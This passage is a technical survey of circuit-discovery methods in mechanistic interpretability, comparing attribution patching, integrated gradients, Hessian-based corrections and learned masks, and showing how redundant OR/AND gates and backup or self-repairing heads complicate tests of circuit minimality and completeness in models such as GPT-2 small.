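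Syed and colleagues tested how well each method's ranking separated the edges of hand-found circuits from all the others. EAP did best on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the third. This was surprising because EAP only roughly approximates the effects that ACDC measures. On the docstring model, a linear fit between EAP's scores and the exact effects had an R² of only 0.27, and the scores tended to be about twice the size of the exact effects. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, since they may contain unnecessary edges themselves.

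Like patching, the score depends on the corrupted prompt, so an edge that carries the same value on the clean and corrupted prompts scores zero. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks components without corrupted prompts, by looking for gradient directions shared by paraphrases of the same prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, these rankings matched or beat those of EAP and its variants, although the evaluation still used corrupted activations.

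### Learning a mask

Another approach is to train the selection. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each edge a mask z between 0 and 1, and the edge then carries

z × (clean value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value).

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, so that the masked model's output stays close to the original's while the share of closed edges rises towards a target. During training, a learned parameter and a random draw set each mask to a value between −0.1 and 1.1, which the method then clips to between 0 and 1. Many masks are therefore exactly 0 or 1, which leaves little doubt about whether their edges are in the circuit.

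Because the masks change together, training can account for interactions between edges that scoring a single edge misses. However, the search is slower and involves many more choices. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, initialized masks from gradient scores, trained them for 1,000 steps, and tuned ten settings, including the target share of closed edges.

### What a ranking guarantees

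Keeping the top k edges doesn't guarantee that the circuit is minimal in any sense, or even faithful, because the researcher chooses k and the ranking doesn't indicate where to cut. The same is true of using a threshold on the scores, ACDC's threshold or the target in Edge Pruning.

A top-k circuit can keep an edge into a head but drop every edge out of it, so the kept edge can't affect the output. It can also keep two high-scoring edges that cancel each other, although the model would work as well without the pair. The ranking can also lose edges that matter. When two paths do the same job, each may score close to zero, and the cut then removes both.

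A researcher can do a little better by running the faithfulness test at every k and taking the smallest k that passes. Removing the last edge added then makes the circuit fail, so the circuit is quasi-minimal, the weakest of the four kinds of minimality. This guarantee comes from the tests rather than the scores. Much smaller circuits may still exist that skip some of the high-ranked edges.

### Zero gradients and saturation

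EAP fails most completely when the metric is the KL divergence from the model's own output. On the clean run this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using metrics such as the logit difference.

A milder version can affect any metric. If the metric is flat around the clean value and drops steeply further along, the gradient misses the drop. This happens, for example, when a component has already pushed a later function to its limit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives such near-zero gradients as the reason for EAP-IG, a variant by Hanna and colleagues that uses integrated gradients. It replaces the single gradient with the average of m gradients, taken at points along a straight line between the clean and corrupted inputs:

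score = (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e.

The average also solves the problem with KL divergence, because most of the points are away from the clean input.

The name EAP-IG covers several methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish a version that interpolates between the two inputs, one that interpolates between internal activations, and one that takes little compute because it averages the gradients at the two ends only. In papers that don't specify the version, "EAP-IG" usually refers to the first.

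EAP-IG moves all the edges together along the interpolation line, so the score for one edge partly reflects its interactions with the others, whereas patching changes that edge alone. To estimate the effect of a single head, a researcher would have to move only that head, and repeat the process for every head. With ten points per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days of GPU time per task.

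### Cancellation, softmax and products

A head can raise the right answer's logit directly and lower it through a later head. When these two effects are large and nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating either one can hide the head's total effect or reverse its sign. AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, repeats the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time. The two effects then no longer cancel in every pass, so averaging the absolute values of the results makes the head detectable again. When a query or key changes, AtP* also recomputes the attention weights exactly.

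Attention weights need this care because softmax makes them add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with value 1 and ignores a third with value 0. The head's output is 1. If the first position's attention score is suppressed, softmax moves its weight to the second and the output is still 1. The output changes only when both scores are suppressed, so the two positions act like an OR gate.

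The gradient has the same blind spot. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the attention weights, and let gⱼ be the slope of the output with respect to weight sⱼ. The slope with respect to the attention score behind that weight is

sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ).

If the positions that get most of the attention contribute equally, the differences in brackets are zero, and positions with little attention add almost nothing. The queries and keys that direct the head's attention therefore score close to zero, even when the output depends on them.

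Products cause the opposite error. An attention score is a query times a key, and both depend on the same stream. Suppose the stream has the value 3, the query is 4 times the stream and the key is 5 times the stream, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the stream to zero lowers the score by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 360. This is twice the true effect because the gradient includes the change once through the query and again through the key.

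Edin and colleagues address these problems with GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which changes the backward pass in three ways. It flattens the softmax when computing its gradient, so that positions with unequal contributions count for more and the gradient no longer vanishes. It halves the gradient at products. It also holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation constant, because otherwise removing one component scales up the rest, which partly hides the loss. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts at once, rather than the effect of patching one part.

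### Curvature in the later layers

A straight line can't follow a curved function, and later layers of a transformer bend the effect of almost any patch. Zhang and Wang work out the size of the resulting error. Let M be the metric, a the clean activation of a component, and δ the change that patching makes to it. The exact effect is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ).

The first term on the right is the attribution estimate, and the other two are its error. The second term measures the curvature of M in the direction of the patch, using the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. The remainder Φ has size at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. If L₃ stays the same, doubling the patch multiplies the second term by four and the bound on Φ by eight.

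In the product example, the attention score is 20x² and x goes from 3 to 0. The attribution estimate is −360. The second derivative is 40, so the second-order term is ½ × 9 × 40 = 180. Adding it gives −180, which is the exact change because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms.

The Hessian of a real model is far too large to write down, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP), Hδ. A second backward pass computes it by differentiating the number ∇M · δ with respect to a. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimate took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution.

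Zhang and Wang argue that the curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched component rather than from the component's own activation function. This must be right for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear map. Their case is weaker for neurons. They report that the curvature of the whole network bears almost no relation to that of the neuron's activation function, but the local formula they test omits the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron, which scales any effect the neuron has. In their own results for Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4% for neurons patched after it. Only the activation function lies between those two points, so patching neurons after it avoids most of the error.

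### A score for doubtful estimates

The same calculation provides a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a component's reliability score as the size of the second term divided by that of the first:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|).

If the curvature term is a tenth the size of the gradient term, it changes the estimate of an edge's effect by about a tenth, and if the two are equal in size, it can double the estimate or cancel it. The gradient score leaves out curvature and the other higher-order terms, so it can be too low when the patch is large.

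On Pythia-410M, the components with a score above 0.3 included 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects. The share of components it flags is hard to predict, since the same threshold flagged 40% of components in one analysis of Pythia-410M and 7% in another.

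The reliability score needs the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so a researcher who has computed one already has the other. Correcting only the flagged components, as Zhang and Wang recommend, therefore saves little time. The flags are more useful for choosing where to use methods that take more computation, such as a correction in several steps or an exact measurement.

### When one correction isn't enough

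If the patch is large, the curvature at the starting point may be a poor guide to the rest of the path, and the correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and computes the slope and curvature at the start of each one. This reduces the upper bound on the remainder by a factor of K², so with five steps the bound is 1/25 of its single-step value.

The table gives the mean absolute error, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, for the five components with the largest exact effects on each task. In factual completion, the model finishes a statement of fact. The integrated gradients method in the table changes one head at a time, so it differs from EAP-IG.

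| Model and task | Attribution | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients, 10 points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
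| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow | 71.4 |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the error on IOI from 22.3% to 47.5% because the patches were too large for the second-order expansion to be accurate. Five steps brought the error down to 18%, and using more than ten helped little. If a one-step correction is larger than the estimate itself, researchers should not trust either number.

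The corrections did very well on IOI in most models but poorly on factual completion, where errors of 40% to 65% remained. Curvature can't explain all of the remaining error. If it did, integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M the IOI error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35.

GIM did worse than plain attribution in most of these comparisons, partly because it has a different target. In a separate test across all heads in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, while AtP* reached 2.9% and the one-step HVP correction reached 1.0%. These errors are typical for an average head. Effects are much harder to estimate for the heads where they are largest, and those heads determine what goes into the circuit.

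### Head L4H11

Plain attribution almost misses L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting both from zero), a head in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, although Wang and colleagues listed it as a previous-token head. Zhang and Wang patched each of the model's 144 heads on 50 prompts and compared the measured effects with the attribution estimates.

| | Effect of L4H11 | Rank among 144 heads |
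|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution | 0.174 | 27 |
| One-step HVP | 0.404 | 12 |

Attribution underestimated the importance of L4H11 by a factor of 4.4. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, and a researcher who kept the top 26 by attribution would have correctly included 25 heads but left out L4H11, the seventh most important in the model. L4H11 was also the only head missing from the top 15 and the top 20. A summary such as "96% overlap with the exact ranking" therefore hides an error that matters a good deal for a claim about necessity.

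The reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, which clearly flagged the head but still understated the error. The true error was 0.591, or 3.4 times the estimate, and the correction recovered only 0.230 of it. Because the remainder was larger than the curvature term, it would have been sensible to respond to the flag by patching the head exactly, which takes one extra run per prompt.

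Zhang and Wang acknowledge that better scores for single components don't determine whether a circuit is complete or minimal. Even perfect scores would give only the exact effect of removing each part alone from the full model. The previous section showed that this implies little about removing parts together. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, likewise note that accurate single effects don't imply a faithful circuit.

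### Variation across prompts and settings

An exact score still describes only one edge on one pair of prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small for each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For EAP scores, it often exceeded the mean. When scores are averaged over a small set of prompts, a few prompts may therefore be enough to rank an edge highly.

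To see how this affects whole circuits, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the search with EAP-IG on each. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Circuits were more alike when the prompts were newly generated (0.79) or paraphrased (0.80).

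The search settings mattered even more. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of estimator, averaging method and replacement value, and compared each circuit with the median circuit. On IOI the index fell as low as 0.07, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs, and circuits that fail at the task would be expected to have little in common. The greater-than results are stronger evidence that the settings matter, because six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs, yet their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.

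Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The results above fall well short of that threshold.

### Rankings on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for methods that find circuits. It fixes the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the metric for four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit's faithfulness is its logit difference, rescaled so that the model with everything ablated scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and gets two scores. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against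 size, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

Attribution and learned masks did best among the methods Mueller and colleagues tested. Mondorf and colleagues name the input version of EAP-IG as the strongest overall. They then averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. On the hidden test set, this hybrid raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 and tied with EAP-IG on CMD at 0.03. The table compares methods on the public test set, averaging over IOI in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B and multiple-choice questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

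| Method | Mean CPR | Mean CMD | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.77 | 0.054 | Zhang and Wang |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.54 | 0.041 | Zhang and Wang |
| One-step HVP | 1.54 | 0.034 | Zhang and Wang |
| Hybrid of four methods | 1.76 | 0.03 | Mondorf and colleagues |
| Five-step HVP | 1.78 | 0.023 | Zhang and Wang |

The ranking of methods varies. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.29, against 2.15 for five-step HVP. Edin and colleagues report the best results on the circuit track for GIM, even though it estimates the effects of single heads badly. Relevance patching (RelP), a 2025 method, replaces gradients with fixed rules for passing credit back through each layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP in two of MIB's attribution methods and reports that it works well for both edges and neurons. These papers compare different sets of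 methods and tasks, so their results don't give a single ranking. The clearest result is that plain EAP performs much worse than the other methods.

The benchmark has two drawbacks for studying minimality. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits had on average a larger logit difference than the full model. A method can therefore raise its CPR by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. The model does use those parts, so CMD is the better guide to what the model does. Both scores also give every circuit size equal weight, so circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for 90% of the area. The hand-found circuits for IOI and greater-than have about 3% and 1% of the edges in GPT-2 small, and a method could do badly in that range with almost no effect on its score.

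Ranking circuits by faithfulness can also put the wrong one first. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC or a mask-learning method had found for the same task. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. Some disagreement is natural, because KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, while the test on new prompts covers only the answer. The disagreement still makes a small lead in faithfulness a poor reason to choose one circuit over another.

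### Screening, flagging and confirming

Gradient estimates are unnecessary in a very small model. Patching each of the 305 edges in the two-layer induction model separately takes 305 runs per prompt, so researchers can measure every edge's effect exactly. In GPT-2 small and larger models, gradient scores help researchers choose which edges to measure.

1. **Screen.** Score every edge with EAP-IG, or with EAP and a metric other than KL divergence. Keep the scores for each prompt as well as the average. Then repeat the scoring on 100 bootstrap samples, which for GPT-2 small takes minutes, and note which edges move in and out of the top k.

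2. **Flag.** Compute the reliability score and flag edges above 0.3, or above 0.1 if there is time to check more. Also flag edges close to the cut, edges whose scores change sign between prompts, and query and key edges of heads that divide their attention between similar positions. Add a random sample of low-scoring edges, because the aim is to find the next L4H11 as well as to confirm the edges already at the top.

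3. **Confirm.** Patch the flagged edges exactly, along with those that the final claim will mention by name, and replace the estimates with the measurements. If the sample of low-scoring edges turns up large effects, enlarge it before making a cut.

4. **Prune.** Choose the smallest k whose circuit passes the faithfulness test on new prompts, then remove edges from it one at a time with exact tests. Syed and colleagues recommend this combination of EAP and ACDC, which did better on the docstring task than EAP alone. With 1,000 edges left, one pass takes 1,000 tests instead of 32,923. Repeating the passes until nothing more comes out makes the circuit locally minimal.

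The sample in the second step can also improve the unchecked estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang took exact measurements of some neurons, spread evenly over the range of scores, and shifted the estimates for all the other neurons by the median error. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the shift made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

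## Removing parts together: redundant and backup paths

Removing one part at a time can mislead a researcher about what a model needs, even when each effect is measured exactly. If either of two heads can copy the right name to the output, removing just one changes nothing, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the model doesn't need to copy the name.

### Two gates worked through

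Two inputs, a and b, are each 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. An OR gate outputs y = a + b − ab, and an AND gate outputs y = ab. Both gates output 1 when both inputs are clean and 0 when both are corrupted.

The table gives the output lost in each removal and the loss each gradient method predicts. Each input changes by 1, so the predicted loss equals the gradient. For input a, the gradient is 1 − b in the OR gate and b in the AND gate.

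| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss, removing a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Exact loss, removing b alone | 0 | 1 |
| Exact loss, removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient score of each input at the clean point | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient score of each input at the corrupted point | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated-gradient score of each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Integrated gradients moves both inputs together from 0 to 1. When both equal t, the gradient for each input is 1 − t in the OR gate and t in the AND gate, and both average 0.5 over the path. The method therefore gives every input the same score, although both inputs are necessary in the AND gate and neither is necessary in the OR gate. The 0.5 is also the average of two exact measurements, the drop in output from removing a while b is present and the drop once b is gone. These drops are 0 and 1 in the OR gate, and the reverse in the AND gate.

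The gradient at the clean point, by contrast, correctly predicts the effect of removing any one input. With b held fixed, y changes linearly with a, so the curvature error that Zhang and Wang analysed doesn't arise. The score of zero in the OR gate is accurate for the removal of one input, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the function.

For two inputs, joint removal is enough to show how they combine. Subtracting the two single losses from the joint loss gives 1 for an OR gate, −1 for an AND gate and 0 for inputs that contribute independently. With three redundant inputs, removing any pair still causes no loss, which appears only when all three are removed. In an OR gate with n inputs, integrated gradients give each input a score of 1/n. Ten interchangeable heads would each score 0.1, so a researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring parts could discard all ten.

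### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for such gates in a real model. They added a third kind, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share, as in y = a + b. All three are easy to build from transformer parts. In their toy model, two heads each output 1, and a function based on ReLU receives the sum, x. ReLU(x − 1) is above zero only if both heads are present, which makes an AND gate. 1 − ReLU(1 − x) reaches 1 with one head and stays there with two, which makes an OR gate. Plain ReLU(x) makes an ADDER gate. Any function that levels off can therefore produce redundancy, without a special mechanism for it.

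To tell the gates apart, Chen and colleagues run the same search twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and compare the two circuits:

- An edge that only the noising search finds belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that only the denoising search finds belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that both searches find belongs to an ADDER gate.

The gradients in the table above follow this rule. For AND they are non-zero only at the clean point, for OR they are non-zero only at the corrupted point, and for y = a + b they are 1 at both. Telling the gates apart requires keeping the two scores separate. When Chen and colleagues apply their method to EAP, they also add the two scores to rank the edges. For a two-input gate, that sum is exactly twice the integrated-gradient score. It brings OR edges into the circuit but doesn't distinguish them from AND edges.

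The sorting was checked on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same node. The table shows how much of the node's effect on the output remained, measured in KL divergence.

| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Part of this very clean pattern follows from how the edges were sorted, since an edge counts as OR largely because removing it alone has little effect. The more informative result is that removing two OR edges together worsened performance by 0.28, compared with 0.01 for removing either one alone.

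The sorting depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are misclassified as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits the same size. They also acknowledge that the rule can't identify XOR gates. If y = a + b − 2ab, changing one input alters the output under both noising and denoising, so the rule would class both edges as ADDER, even though removing both together changes nothing. The same cancellation made single removals misleading in Hadad and colleagues' network.

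### What the usual searches do with an OR gate

ACDC drops the first edge it tests in an OR gate because the other edge is enough to preserve the output. It then keeps the second edge because removing that one too would change the output. Which edge remains depends on the search order. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one edge, and which one depends on the starting values of the masks. EAP gives both edges a score of zero and can drop the whole gate.

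A faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. To disable the behaviour, a researcher has to remove every OR and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate. The smallest circuit that performs a task is therefore not, in general, the smallest set of edges whose removal stops the model from performing it.

Chen and colleagues removed whole circuits from GPT-2 small and measured the model's remaining accuracy on IOI. Lower accuracy means that the circuit contained more of what the model can use for the task.

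| Search method | Edges removed | Accuracy left, noising search | Accuracy left, combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1,000 | 40% | 33% |
| EAP | 1,000 | 39% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 32% | 26% |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 26% | 21% |
| EAP | 5,000 | 29% | 9% |
| Edge Pruning | 5,000 | 21% | 11% |

EAP gained the most, as expected from the gate example. The combined circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, and they varied less between runs. Over 30 random seeds, two combined circuits of 1,000 edges differed by about 90 fewer edges on average than two ordinary ones for Edge Pruning, and by 22 fewer for ACDC.

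The gates also correspond to the roles Wang and colleagues gave to heads in the IOI circuit. Edges in an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role. For example, one S-inhibition head reads from several induction heads that seem interchangeable. Edges in an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. It is unclear how common redundancy is, because the proportions of gate types depend on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP and Edge Pruning found far fewer OR edges.

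### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered this problem by accident. They had identified three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small and, to check that they hadn't missed any, removed all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search on the damaged model and found other heads that now had large direct effects on the output. They chose eight of these as backup name movers.

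Four of the backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the others, two copy both names equally, one favours the wrong name, and one lowers the logit of the name it attends to. The group's boundary is partly arbitrary, because Wang and colleagues included heads that had no other role and an effect above 2%. The negative name movers also compensated for the knockout by lowering the right answer's logit less, and one of them began to raise it.

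Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which discourages the network from relying on any one part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary, because the same behaviour appeared in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without it, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

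"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although removing a layer should also damage the layers that depend on it. After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

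If the rest of the model makes up for 70% of a removed part's contribution, a knockout shows only the remaining 30%. A search that drops every part whose removal has an effect below some threshold can therefore drop a part that contributes up to 3.3 times that threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda find the same figure somewhat reassuring, because 30% of a large effect is usually still large enough to notice.

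A layer can have a large direct effect and a small total effect even if it has no backup. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate two explanations. In self-repair, a later part supplies the missing signal when the layer is removed. In erasure, a later part always cancels the layer's signal, so removing the layer doesn't change the output. The function is necessary only in self-repair. Removing both the layer and the later part distinguishes the two cases, because the answer then disappears only if the later part was a backup.

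*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found a third explanation that involves no other path at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured came from the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains is scaled up:

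change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been replaced, yet no other component has changed its output. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% with resampling ablation and 100% with zero ablation. A researcher can check for this effect by repeating the knockout with S held at its clean value. If the drop in the logit then matches the direct effect, there is no backup path to look for.

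The rest of the repair varied greatly between tokens for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that the model did better without the head. Part of this repair came from small sets of MLP neurons that stopped opposing the head's output once the head was removed. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt, so Rushing and Nanda's results make it unlikely that researchers could find a fixed list of backups to add to every circuit.

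Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is ablated. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposed. The correction also grows and shrinks with the preceding layer's output, so ablating a layer should weaken the correction that follows it. This would make the total effect smaller than the direct effect even without a backup. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

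### Searching for backups

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so removing every pair takes 10,296 experiments and removing every set of three takes 487,344. Wang and colleagues found the backups with a method that needs far fewer. They removed a whole group with a known role and then measured the effect of every other head again, which takes one more pass over the heads. This method finds backups only for groups that the researcher already knows about, so a researcher who has missed one of two equal paths from the start has no group to remove.

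Denoising helps when two paths are redundant, since restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. It works less well for backups that become active only when the main path fails. In a fully corrupted run the main path has already failed, but the backup's inputs are corrupted too, and restoring its clean output only brings back the very weak output it had in the intact model.

### Two different tests of minimality

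Wang and colleagues designed their tests with redundancy in mind. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit C is ablated, let M be the full model, and let C∖K be the circuit without the parts in K. A circuit is complete if

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in C.

It is minimal if, for every part v in C,

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for some set K of the other parts.

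One well-chosen K per part is enough to pass the minimality test, and for most heads Wang and colleagues removed the other heads of the same class. The completeness test covers every subset of the circuit, so testing a sample of subsets can refute completeness but not establish it. Chen and colleagues also found that scores from small samples were unstable. For ACDC circuits, five sampled sets gave an average incompleteness of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6.

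They prefer to remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour disappears. This is the K = C case of the completeness test. It is much more stable, but a circuit that includes only one of an AND gate's two inputs can still pass, because removing either input stops the gate.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, use a stricter kind of minimality. They studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which receives a set of data points and writes a formula that fits them. They looked for the heads and MLP blocks that make the model write a particular operator, such as sin or log. Let P be the accuracy on that operator. Their circuit is minimal if, for every component c in it,

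|P(M) − P(C∖{c})| ≥ δ,

with δ set to 10 percentage points. The same δ is the tolerance for faithfulness, so passing means that every single removal takes the circuit to or beyond the limit of what counts as faithful. For completeness, they remove the whole circuit from the model and require accuracy to fall below 25%.

The OR gate shows how much the two approaches differ. The model consists of both inputs, and a circuit can contain one or both.

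| Test | Circuit {a} | Circuit {a, b} |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | pass | pass |
| Minimal, Wang and colleagues | pass | pass |
| Minimal, van Breda and Acar | pass | fail |
| Complete, Wang and colleagues | fail | pass |
| Complete, van Breda and Acar | fail | pass |

Wang and colleagues' test accepts {a, b} because a matters once b is removed. Passing the test therefore shows that each part matters in at least one setting, but it doesn't establish any of the four kinds of minimality that Hadad and colleagues define. Even quasi-minimality requires one part whose removal makes the circuit fail, and {a, b} has no such part. The check on the symbolic-regression model establishes local minimality but nothing stronger.

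van Breda and Acar nonetheless write that their search finds the minimal subset of components. It is an evolutionary search called PATCHES, which keeps many candidate circuits, scores them on size and accuracy, and generates new ones from the best. Such a search can escape some of the traps of greedy removal but gives no guarantee of finding the smallest circuit. Their own comparison shows why the difference matters. They also ran a greedy method that sweeps back and forth over the components until it can remove nothing more, which should leave a locally minimal circuit. The resulting circuits were generally larger than those from PATCHES.

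Of the paper's 28 circuits, 13 passed all three tests. The OR-gate table shows that no circuit can pass all three when the model has a perfect backup, because {a} is incomplete and {a, b} is not minimal. The 13 passes are therefore mild evidence that the model has no full backup for those operators, at least under the replacement values used. Completeness failures are harder to interpret because, in most of the cases the paper discusses, accuracy stayed above 25% even with every component ablated, so the replacement values must have carried part of the answer.

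Their tolerance was also looser than the formulas imply. They accepted a 50-component circuit for log whose first guess was right 66% of the time, compared with 31% for the full model, although a limit on the absolute difference should have excluded it. The components left out of that circuit seem to have worked against log on balance, much as negative name movers work against the correct name. The circuits were also large, containing 40% to 78% of the model's components.

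### Does a backup belong in the circuit?

There are good reasons to leave backups out. A circuit should describe how the model produces its answer, and a silent backup contributes almost nothing to that answer in an ordinary run. It becomes active in a state created by the researcher, and McGrath and colleagues point out that this state never occurs in normal use. Adding backups also makes the circuit larger and harder to understand. If they vary from prompt to prompt, or if the repair comes from layer normalisation, there may be no definite set to add. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that backups don't fit well into the usual definition of a circuit.

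The case for including backups in a circuit depends on how people use circuits. Someone who tries to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit will fail if a backup restores the behaviour. A claim that the model needs a certain head is a claim about what happens without that head, including what the backup does. Wang and colleagues' completeness test follows this reasoning, because a circuit that omits the backups stops behaving like the model once the main heads are removed from both.

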